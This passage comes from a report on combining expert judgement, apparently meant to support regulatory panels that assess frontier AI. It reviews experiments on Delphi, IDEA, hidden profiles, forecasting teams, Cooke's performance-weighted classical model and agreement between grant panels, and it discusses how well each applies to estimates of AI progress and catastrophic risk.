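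Most of the improvement came from averaging. The students in the Delphi groups were wrong by about 9.2 points on average when they first answered alone. The plain average of each group's first answers was wrong by about 6.2 points, and the second round reduced this to 5.6. A convener who had polled the students once and averaged their answers would therefore have got about 85 per cent of the improvement. The gain beyond averaging was statistically significant for Delphi but not for nominal groups. However, the students had little to tell one another because they all drew on the same general knowledge. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured exchange to help much more when members hold different information.

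The students' opinions of the methods poorly predicted accuracy. Those who met in person rated their group's cooperation highly, but the free-discussion groups had the least confidence in their answers. The Delphi participants perceived the most disagreement and had the most confidence. This matters to a regulator who needs panelists to stand behind a finding, because panelists may find a meeting pleasant without trusting its conclusions.

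### Tests of the IDEA protocol

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of starfish of a destructive species that divers would count on one reef. They recruited 76 people, mostly with ecological backgrounds, divided them into eight groups and ran the exercise by email and one conference call. Fifty-eight of them completed both rounds, and the researchers could check the answers to 13 of the 14 questions within months.

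On the researchers' measure of error, the typical person's score fell from 0.042 in the first round to 0.035 after discussion, and the typical group average fell from 0.032 to 0.027. Calibration also improved. The ranges that groups gave with 80 per cent confidence contained the truth for 69 per cent of the questions at first and 77 per cent after discussion, or about one more question out of 13.

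On the starfish question, discussion helped one participant correct a mistake that no formula for combining the answers would have revealed. The participant's best estimate in the first round was 60 starfish for each two-minute tow of a diver behind a boat. The participant noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14.

Most of the other changes were small. People revised a median of three best estimates each, and typically about two thirds of a person's revisions improved accuracy. Only 52 per cent of the changes to group averages did so, which is close to chance. Combining all 58 people's estimates gave no better results than groups of five to nine. Participants' years of experience and ratings of their own expertise did not predict their accuracy.

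In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to evaluating disputed science. They asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, to judge 25 published findings that other scientists had already tried to reproduce. The participants worked in groups of five. Each person first spent about 15 minutes alone with a finding and estimated the probability that the attempt to reproduce it had succeeded. The group then discussed the finding for about 15 minutes, and each member privately gave a second estimate.

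Discussion improved 254 of the 625 individual judgments, worsened 121 and left 250 unchanged. The average Brier score fell by 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.04. The gain was modest, given that participants' first-round scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251, but 20 of the 25 participants became more accurate. The participants' average probability was on the correct side of 50 per cent for 84 per cent of the claims.

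Simple surveys have sometimes done as well. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier project in which the average answers to a survey, with no discussion, were on the correct side for 18 of 21 experiments, or 86 per cent. In other projects, the figure for surveys was only 58 to 67 per cent. The projects used different claims, so the differences could come from the protocol or from the difficulty of the claims. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a later test, found that the predictions of both beginners and more experienced participants beat chance on most measures, but their correlations with the outcomes, 0.18 and 0.25 respectively, were too weak to rule out chance.

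Neither the reef study nor the 2023 study had a control group that made a second estimate without discussion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving people time to reconsider. Rowe and Wright mention Delphi experiments in which such control groups did at least as well as groups that received feedback, although the feedback was usually only averages.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

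Discussion should be most useful when members know different things, but groups often fail to use what only one person knows. Suppose four evaluators must decide which of two models, A and B, is more dangerous. There are eight warning signs about A and five about B, all equally strong. All four have seen the five signs about B, but the eight about A are split among them, two each. Each evaluator would therefore choose B on their own, although the full evidence favours A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no one can see the best answer until the members combine what they know.

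Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. The full information favoured one candidate, and when every member read all of it, 83 per cent of the groups chose that candidate. When the researchers gave each member only part of the information, so that members initially leaned towards someone else, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose the best candidate. The members could have pooled all the information by talking, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew.

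Shared facts come up more often in group discussion partly because more people can mention them. If each person who knows a fact has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members of a group has an 87 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.6⁴), while a fact known to only one has a 40 per cent chance. With eight members, the gap widens to 98 per cent against 40. If a longer or better-run meeting doubles each person's chance of mentioning a fact to 80 per cent, a shared fact is almost certain to come up in a group of four, and an unshared one has an 80 per cent chance.

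*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared information, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. It made no difference whether they talked face to face or by computer. Groups that brought out more of the unshared information made better decisions. Group size, the amount of information and whether members could demonstrate that an answer was correct also affected the results.

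Groups can do better when the task is presented differently or when their members disagree beforehand. In a murder-mystery experiment by Stasser and Stewart (1992), about two thirds of groups found the culprit when told that the clues were sufficient to solve the case, but only about a third did when told that they might have to make a judgment on incomplete evidence. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that groups whose members disagreed before meeting were more likely to find the best option, even if none of them had initially favoured it.

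These experiments do not show that polling is better than discussion. If a regulator polled the four evaluators in the example, all four would answer B without sharing their separate pieces of evidence about A. Free discussion brings out some of that evidence, though often too little to change the answer. An organiser who asked each evaluator for a list of warning signs as well as a verdict could combine the lists without holding a meeting.

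Members who have already made up their minds may not change them even after the group pools its facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people written accounts of discussions in which all the relevant facts had come out, and many still stuck to their first preference. Asking for private estimates at the start, as all three mixed designs do, protects independence and preserves disagreement, but people may then defend those estimates. Hemming and colleagues saw participants cling to their first estimates in this way.

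### Seeing other people's answers

The best-known experimental evidence against exchange comes from a study in which participants shared numbers but not reasons. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about geography and crime statistics, five times each. Between answers, some students saw their group's average estimate, some saw every estimate, and some saw nothing. Those who saw other people's answers converged and became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. An organiser who looked only at the narrow final spread would therefore have overestimated the group's knowledge.

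Simon Farrell, a psychologist, pointed out in a reply that the individual students had become more accurate, because poor guesses moved towards a fairly good average. Both accounts can be right, since individual guesses can improve in this way without the average improving.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola put 1,360 people into online groups, asked them to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar, and let them revise their answers after seeing other people's. The group average became more accurate in groups where everyone was connected to the same number of others. In groups where one central person was visible to everyone, the average drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was good.

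The improvement in the evenly connected groups depended on which members changed their estimates. Suppose a company's research has sped up by a factor of 2.0, and three experts first estimate 1.9, 3.2 and 3.9, for a mean of 3.0. The table shows what happens if some or all of them move halfway towards that mean.

| Who moves | Second estimates | New mean | Distance between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
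| All three | 2.45, 3.10, 3.45 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the two less accurate experts | 1.90, 3.10, 3.45 | 2.82 | 1.55 |
| Only the most accurate expert | 2.45, 3.20, 3.90 | 3.18 | 1.45 |

The spread narrows from an initial 2.0 in all three cases, but the mean improves only when the more accurate expert revises less. Becker and colleagues found that more accurate participants revised less. Rowe and Wright had reported the same pattern in Delphi groups, where panelists who were more accurate in the first round changed their estimates less in later rounds, so the average moved towards their estimates. Evidence is mixed on whether confident panelists also revise less. If confidence and accuracy do not go together, a mistaken expert who refuses to revise can move the group's average further from the correct answer.

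Convergence among experts is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a large IDEA exercise on African wildlife, experts' estimates became more precise in the second round for 85 per cent of vertebrate scores and 88 per cent of plant scores. The discussion had led the experts to read the questions more consistently, but no one could check most of the scores against a known answer.

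Seeing other panelists' reasons appears to help people decide whether to change their forecasts. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996), some panelists saw the group's average between rounds, some saw other panelists' reasons without the average, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. Panelists in the other two conditions made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy. Someone who sees that they differ from the average is under pressure to move toward it, but can't tell from the average whether the group is right.

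In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers, even when only four groups were combined.

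This result supports discussion, even when it aims at consensus, but it came from many small groups that did not hear one another. A mistake accepted at one table could not spread to the next, whereas the Zurich students who saw every estimate all saw the same numbers. A regulator with 20 experts could copy this arrangement by forming four panels of five and averaging their findings. The panels would still share any errors that came from reading the same test report.

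Together, the results favour exchanges in which people give reasons, nobody's view is much more visible than anyone else's, and the organiser records private answers beforehand. No experiment varied all of these features, so their separate contributions are uncertain. The evidence is most direct for sharing reasons rather than only averages, because Rowe and Wright compared the two in the same experiment. Support for separate small panels comes mainly from one event with general-knowledge questions.

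### Forecasting teams in the Good Judgment Project

The largest trial of teamwork in forecasting took place in a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them for probabilities of political and economic events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a given date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in online teams (Mellers et al., 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Team members shared information and challenged one another's reasoning, but each entered their own probability, so the teams combined group discussion with individual polling.

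Team members were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner, reports that after the first year, teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than individuals. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the teams attracted better forecasters. The difference may still reflect more than the exchange of information, since working in a team can also motivate people to look for news and update their forecasts more often. That motivation would be a real benefit of meeting for a panel that has months to work.

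The figure does not show how much teams would beat a well-combined average of people working alone. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) partly answers this, using 261 questions from the tournament and more than 2,400 forecasters. Prediction markets were more accurate than the simple mean of the forecasts people submitted directly. Team forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and corrected the result for underconfidence. Both teamwork and these adjustments contributed to the teams' accuracy.

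The project also placed the top 2 per cent of its first-year forecasters in elite teams, which did better still. It chose the members for their accuracy, so this was not a randomised comparison of teamwork.

### How far these results apply to disputes about AI

Most of the people in these experiments were students or volunteers, and many of the questions had answers that could be looked up. Rowe and Wright complained that experimenters often tested a simplified Delphi, in which uninformed panelists answered artificial questions and saw averages instead of reasons. Such tests may understate how well the method works for specialists. The Good Judgment Project and the reef study used more realistic questions, but these had clear answers that arrived within months. The question of whether AI caused a doubling in the pace of research may never have such an answer.

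Researchers also disagree about what would happen in a real committee. Graefe and Armstrong's students had no bosses present and shared about $15 per group in prize money. Graefe and Armstrong expected free discussion to do worse in groups with a hierarchy and more at stake. Rowe and Wright suggested that free discussion might instead help a real committee more than a restrictive procedure could, because its members care about the result and know which colleagues to trust on which subject. They called this conjecture and still recommended Delphi.

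Specialists can also share an error that no procedure for exchanging views will correct. Wintle and colleagues recall a project in which experts forecast whether five cancer-biology studies would replicate. Seventy-three per cent of the forecasts were for success, but none of the five studies replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. Better feedback would probably not have helped much, because most of the experts would have read reasons for the optimistic view they already held.

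The experiments are least informative about confidential evidence. In a hidden-profile experiment, members fail to mention facts that they are free to share, but a member of a panel on a frontier model may have read a developer's unredacted files under an agreement that forbids discussing them. That member can enter a different number in the second round, but the other panelists will see only that someone disagrees. The Zurich students were in a similar position, since they saw one another's estimates but could not tell which were well founded.

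## Tests of expert weighting on questions with known answers

Most organisers in these experiments weighted every participant's answer equally. A convener who knew which experts judge their own uncertainty well might do better by giving them more weight. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician in Delft, and his colleagues proposed a way to identify such experts, which Cooke calls the classical model. The organiser asks the experts seed questions from their own field, scores the answers, and uses the scores as weights on the disputed question. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) counts 107 panels that have used the method.

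### From seed questions to weights

1. Each expert answers a set of seed questions, often about ten, and the target questions on which the convener wants a finding. For every quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who gives 20, 40 and 60 for a model's score on a test sees a 5 per cent chance that the true score is below 20, an even chance that it is below 40, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 60.
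2. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy on the seed questions, a form of calibration.
3. The analyst scores each expert's informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get a weight of zero.
5. For each target question, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions (linear pooling).

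The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert judges uncertainty perfectly, 5 per cent of the true values should fall in the lowest bin over many questions, 45 per cent in each of the middle bins and 5 per cent in the highest. Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that actually fell in each bin, and N the number of seed questions. The mismatch is:

I = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

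An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI, which is roughly the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

For informativeness, the analyst takes a range wide enough to hold every expert's answers and the true value, plus a 10 per cent margin at each end. Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of that range covered by the expert's four bins. The score for one question is:

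0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The analyst averages this over the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, percentile estimates of 20, 40 and 60 score 0.56, and estimates of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. Expert A's answers are typically as wide as the first of these sets, and expert B's are as narrow as the second. Expert C's fall in between, with answers like 30, 40 and 50.

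| Expert | True values in the four bins | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 80% |
| B | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.76 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| C | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |

A has the best accuracy score possible with ten questions. B's ranges missed eight of the ten true values, while a well-calibrated expert would miss about one. B therefore has almost no weight here even before the cut-off, compared with a third of the total under equal weights and about half if the analyst used informativeness alone. Any cut-off between B's accuracy and C's reduces B's weight to exactly zero, so B's answer to the disputed question is ignored however much B knows about it.

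The analyst usually chooses the cut-off by trying each possible value and keeping the one whose weighted combination scores best on the seed questions. If that value is above 0.10, C also drops out and A's answer alone becomes the finding. In a review of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that one expert likewise received all the weight in 15 of them, or in 13 under a variant that adjusts the weights from question to question. Adding the other experts did not improve on the best expert's score, though they had usually not done terribly.

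One of these studies resembles the dispute over Anthropic's pace because it concerned a hypothetical world that nobody can observe. Nine specialists estimated what fishing and other benefits of the Great Lakes would have been worth if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species. The 13 seed questions asked for figures from 2006, such as the weight of fish landed, that US agencies had not yet published. The weighted combination gave seven of the experts no weight. Its statistical accuracy on the seed questions was 0.93, compared with 0.04 for the equally weighted combination. On the target questions, the two gave similar median estimates of the damage and differed mainly in their ranges, which were 34 per cent wider on average with equal weights.

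### The validation record

Experts often judge their own uncertainty badly. Colson and Cooke scored 320 experts from the 33 studies, and only 87 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, the usual level for rejecting a hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. Still, about four fifths of the panels had at least one expert above 0.05, and about two thirds had at least two.

Conveners cannot easily find these people by reputation. The same review describes work on six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them could also produce poorly calibrated combined judgments.

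An analyst can test performance weights on the same seed questions that produced them (an in-sample test) or on questions held back from the weighting (cross-validation). In-sample results favour performance weights, because the analyst has already used the answers to choose the experts and the cut-off. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran both tests on the 33 studies, all conducted between 2006 and March 2015. For cross-validation, they computed the weights from about 80 per cent of a study's seed questions and scored the combination on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold back two, and they averaged the results over all 45.

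Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. An earlier draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), lists the studies' subjects, which include volcanoes, errors by air traffic controllers, antibiotic resistance and political violence.

| Test | Studies in which performance weights beat equal weights | Typical ratio of scores (performance to equal) |
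|---|---|---|
| 33 studies, in-sample | 32 | 3.36 |
| 33 studies, weights from 80% of the questions | 26 | 1.44 |
| 33 studies, weights from half of the questions | 22 | 1.28 |
| 49 studies, weights from 80% of the questions | 42 | 1.63 |

The score in this table is accuracy multiplied by informativeness. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, performance weights would score higher in at least 26 of 33 studies only about one time in 1,000, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. But most of the in-sample advantage disappears in cross-validation. The later result is stronger, although it is not independent because its 49 studies include the earlier 33. Unless Cooke and his co-authors' recalculation changed the earlier results, performance weights must have scored higher in all 16 added studies.

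On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, performance weights were less statistically accurate than equal weights, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54. They scored better overall because they were about twice as informative, which Cooke and colleagues equate to ranges about half as wide. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. A convener who most fears false confidence may still prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

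The advantage varied greatly across the 33 studies, with score ratios ranging from 0.44 in a study of surgical procedures to 7.5 in a study of flight crew errors. The best predictor of the advantage was the statistical accuracy of the best expert. The number of experts and the number of seed questions did not predict it. Performance weights therefore help most when at least one panel member judges uncertainty well, and they cannot make up for the lack of such a member.

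### Whether the differences between experts are real

One expert can score highest on a panel even if all its members are equally good. Cooke and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences in scores by scrambling the answers within each panel 1,000 times. In each scramble, every answer given to a scrambled expert came from a randomly chosen panel member, and each real answer was used once. Scrambling should narrow the gaps between scores if some experts are consistently better than others, but not if the gaps are due to chance.

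If chance explained all the differences between experts, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95 per cent of its scrambled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, in which case performance weights there would reflect luck.

The test shows that the differences persist from one seed question to the next, but not that they persist on the target questions or that ten seed questions are enough to identify the best expert. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues computed the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to the full amount, depending on which three questions the researchers left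 out. A regulator has to publish a finding that uses one particular set of weights, but Cooke and colleagues concluded that cross-validation supports the method and not any particular set.

People's habits in stating uncertainty may carry over from one question to another more than their knowledge does. Cooke examined 40 panels of at least ten experts and measured where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 40 per cent of the variation in this position, and differences between experts explained only 8 per cent. However, whether the 90 per cent ranges contained the true value depended more on the expert than on the question. This suggests that seed questions are better at identifying people who give honest ranges than people whose best estimates are closer to the truth.

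Experts' medians also tended to err in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.39. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, even a very large panel would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent experts, though this is a rough comparison because the formula concerns errors in estimates and this correlation concerns percentiles. Weighting cannot remove such shared error because it only chooses among the answers the experts gave.

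### Criticism and replies

The best-known criticism came from the decision analyst Robert Clemen. In *Comments* (2008), he asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and how well it performs on questions not used to set the weights.

Over a large set of questions, experts maximise their expected score by answering honestly, but this does not hold for each answer in a small set. Suppose an expert gives ranges wide enough to contain all ten true values, with five on each side of her medians. Her accuracy score is 0.55. If she deliberately gave one absurd answer that missed the true value, her score would rise to 0.68, because a perfectly calibrated expert should sometimes miss. An evaluator who wanted to influence a finding about a developer might have more reason to do this than a scientist taking part in a study of fish.

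Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the others, and tested the weighted combination on the missing question. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily have been luck. Lin and Cheng repeated the test on more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28, but no significant difference in a set of 40.

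Colson and Cooke reply that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. In their example, one expert says that a coin will land heads 80 per cent of the time and another says 20 per cent. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so the experts get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50 per cent, which is correct. If the analyst leaves out one tail, heads outnumber tails in the remaining tosses and the first expert's weight rises to four fifths. The combined forecast then gives the omitted tail a probability of only 32 per cent. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error, so the test understates the combination's accuracy whichever toss is left out.

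The bias is real, but it is largest when the experts are about equally good. If eight of ten tosses had landed heads, the first expert would have had more than 99.9 per cent of the weight whichever toss the analyst removed. The reply therefore weakens Clemen's result as evidence against performance weights but provides no evidence for them. That evidence has to come from tests that hold back more questions, as Colson and Cooke's did.

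Holding back only two questions out of ten creates a different problem, because the accuracy score then has little power to detect poor combinations. Even a combination that misses both true values scores at least 0.007, whereas expert B scored 0.000005 on ten questions. Colson and Cooke argue that this loss of power affects both kinds of weights equally. But it shrinks the measured difference in accuracy, where equal weights do better, without shrinking the difference in informativeness. When they held back half of the questions, the ratio fell from 1.44 to 1.28. Part of that fall may have occurred because the analyst also had fewer questions for setting the weights.

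Individual scores are also unstable when there are few seed questions. Cooke (2008), replying to Clemen, acknowledged that removing one of ten questions often changes the weighted combination's accuracy score by a factor of two or three. In the example above, one more miss would have reduced expert A's accuracy score from 0.83 to about 0.31.

Cooke co-wrote the tests on the 33 and the 49 studies, so tests by other groups are especially valuable. Colson and Cooke describe one by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani as the most extensive. Performance weights did better on held-back questions in 45 of its 62 studies. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, applied the weights to the second-round estimates from the Great Barrier Reef study described earlier. Only 23 of the 58 participants had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. The researchers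 found that performance weights could improve a group's judgments but were not guaranteed to. Their test of the weights was in-sample, so it probably overstates their benefit. It also shows that weighting can be used in a mixed design, since the participants had already exchanged reasons.

Equal weighting is a strong alternative if the analyst averages the experts' whole distributions. Many organisers instead average the experts' percentiles, which can give a misleadingly precise result. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the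 equally weighted distribution was close to 200.

Across the 49 studies, the typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from the median of the equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times the error from the median of the performance-weighted ones. Most of the gain in best estimates therefore came from combining whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. Compared with equal weights, performance weights reduced the error by only about 12 per cent, and the analysts had set those weights using the same questions on which they measured the error.

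Performance weighting probably has a moderate advantage out of sample. It typically gives much narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration, and somewhat better best estimates. Whether this justifies the work depends on the decision. Halving the width of METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, 1.3 to 3, would not have settled whether the pace had doubled, because the range would still include 2. Narrower ranges could matter more when an estimate is further from a threshold. Equal weighting of whole distributions is a reasonable default, and an organiser should replace it only if performance weights do better in cross-validation on the study's own seed questions.

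### Seed questions for AI evaluators

General-knowledge questions, such as what year a company released a model, are a poor way to score AI evaluators. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on such questions, and that their answers do not predict how well they judge quantities in their own field. Good seed questions require the same knowledge as the target questions, take the same form, and have answers that the experts cannot look up. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the subject review the questions, and they prefer forecasts to questions about past events.

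AI has two convenient sources of such questions. Developers and evaluators have unpublished test results, which an organiser can use immediately. Public benchmarks produce new scores every few months. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| Seed question | When the answer is available | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of 60 unpublished cyber tasks did a certain model complete, counting the best of ten attempts? | Immediately | Judging present ability from incomplete evidence |
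| By how many percentage points did that figure rise after another month of capability elicitation? | Immediately | Judging how far early tests understate ability |
| How many hours did the median engineer in a group of 20 need for a task that the model completed? | Immediately | Comparing models with people |
| What will be the highest score on a certain benchmark four months from now? | In four months | Forecasting progress |

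The second question may be the most useful, because evaluators often disagree about what a model's failure means. An expert who has accurately predicted the gains from further work in the past would deserve more weight in such disputes.

The classical model requires numerical estimates, so an organiser would have to ask by what factor research has sped up rather than whether its pace has doubled. Each question must also specify the software tools, number of attempts and testing time.

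Ten scores from one new model would make a poor set of seed questions. The formula for statistical accuracy treats the questions as independent, but a model that is better than expected on one test will probably be better than expected on others. Suppose the model does better than everyone expected, and nine true values fall between an expert's 50th and 95th percentiles and the tenth above the 95th. The expert's 90% ranges contained nine of the ten values, as they should, but the accuracy score is only 0.003. Organisers should therefore draw the questions from different models, developers, kinds of test and months.

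Using unpublished results can also be unfair, because a panelist who worked on a test, or heard about it from a former colleague, may remember the answer. That person would score well because of access rather than judgment. The organiser could exclude questions on which any panelist has inside knowledge, but fewer questions would remain for a more knowledgeable panel. Asking for forecasts of future scores avoids part of this problem, unless a panelist has seen the next model.

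Seed questions take effort to prepare. For the ice-sheet study, Cooke and colleagues spent more time agreeing on the best ones than generating them. A panel with a few weeks to report might not have time for this, but a standing panel could collect scores over successive questions. The experts and the public also have to accept the seed questions as a fair test, or they will reject the weights.

### Why the scores may not carry over to catastrophic risk

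Even in fields where the classical model is well established, researchers have rarely been able to check its performance on the target questions themselves. According to Colson and Cooke's 2018 review, true values for target questions later became available in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 later ones. The validation record therefore shows mainly that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions. It is plausible that skill also carries over to a target of the same kind as the seed questions, such as next year's benchmark score, but this is much less certain when the target is the probability that an AI system will help cause a mass-casualty attack.

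Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires different knowledge from forecasting a benchmark score. The score depends on the model, the tasks and the testing method. A catastrophe also depends on whether someone wants to cause it and can get the materials, how well the developer's safeguards hold up and how governments respond. An evaluator who forecasts test results accurately may have no special knowledge of terrorists. Colson and Cooke cite a warning by Granger Morgan, a specialist in risk analysis, that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

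Seed questions also cannot test very small probabilities. The most extreme judgments that the classical model examines are an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. Suppose an expert gives a type of event a probability of one in 1,000 when the true figure is one in 100. After 100 independent opportunities, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that no such event had occurred, leaving the expert's mistake undetected. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no comparable series of events to score.

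Performance weights could make a finding on catastrophic risk worse. The evaluators who best predict benchmark scores may be those closest to the developers, and they may share the developers' assumptions about safeguards. A cut-off could then remove the virologist or security specialist who knows most about the later steps towards a disaster but little about how models score on tests. One expert's opinion could end up determining the estimate, as happened in almost half of the 33 studies.

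A convener can limit this danger by dividing the question and using performance weights only for the parts that resemble the seed questions, such as how many steps of a laboratory procedure a model can correctly explain. For parts without comparable seed questions, such as the probability of an attack, the convener should weight experts equally and publish each expert's estimate with its reasons. Publishing the performance-weighted answer beside the equally weighted one would show readers how much the finding depends on the choice of weights.

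## Expert panels in research funding, medicine, seismic safety and trade disputes

Few working panels answer seed questions or learn within months whether they were right. Some of their records still contain comparisons that no AI panel has yet provided. Research funders have sent the same proposals to more than one panel. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed the way its outside advisers vote. Two studies in the 1980s estimated the earthquake hazard at many of the same nuclear plants, one by questioning experts individually and the other by questioning teams. The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows its dispute panels to convene a joint group of experts, but those panels have usually consulted scientists individually.

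### Grant panels that judged the same proposals

Even when the members of a funding panel agree on a proposal, another panel might have scored it differently. The only way to find out is to give both panels the same proposals, and funders rarely pay for that.

Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) compared reviewers' separate scores with scores given after panel discussion, using 65 medical proposals in Finland. They assigned 30 reviewers at random to two panels. In each panel, two reviewers scored each proposal on a six-point scale, and the panel then discussed it and gave it a final score. The researchers measured agreement between the panels using kappa, which is 0 when two sets of scores agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.23 both for the averages of the reviewers' separate scores and for the final scores, so discussion did not increase agreement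 between the panels.

Discussion looked worse on another measure. The two panels' final scores differed by two points or more for 26 per cent of the proposals, while the simple averages differed by that much for 14 per cent. Some of that gap is arithmetical, because averages cluster towards the middle of a scale and so have less room to differ.

Pier and colleagues (2017), in *Your Comments Are Meaner than Your Score*, set up four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and gave them the same pool of applications. After discussion, members within each panel agreed more, but the four panels agreed less with one another. The researchers filmed the meetings and linked the result partly to remarks about how to use the scoring scale, such as telling a colleague that a score did not match the comments. Each panel may therefore have developed its own idea of what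 a given score meant.

For example, suppose two panels of three reviewers score the same proposal from 1 to 6. The first panel's members start at 2, 3 and 4, and the second's at 3, 4 and 5. In the first panel's meeting, someone points out a weakness in the method and all three settle on 2. In the second's, someone makes a good case for the idea and all three settle on 5. Both panels are now unanimous, but the gap between their average scores has grown from one point to three.

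Good evidence shows that discussion brings the members of one panel closer to agreement. *Examining the Value Added by Committee Discussion* (Obrecht and colleagues, 2007) used Canadian research awards to question whether it also improves the result. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of an EU fellowship programme, summarises earlier research on larger panels, which similarly found that discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers without making the final score more reliable. The stronger claim, that discussion drives separate panels further apart, rests mainly on Pier's four panels.

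Even without discussion, separate groups of reviewers would often disagree. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a study in which the correlation between two reviewers' scores was 0.19 in the sciences and 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences. If two reviewers' scores have correlation r, the correlation between the average scores of two groups of k reviewers is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.2, this gives 0.43 for groups of three and 0.71 for groups of ten.

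Suppose that each group chooses the best 20 of 100 proposals. If scores follow a normal distribution, two groups of three would choose about eight of the same proposals, and two groups of ten would choose 11 or 12. Choosing at random would give an average of four. Researchers expect slightly less agreement. In a survey reported in *Can't We Do Better?*, more than half thought that at least half of the choices would differ between two panels of ten.

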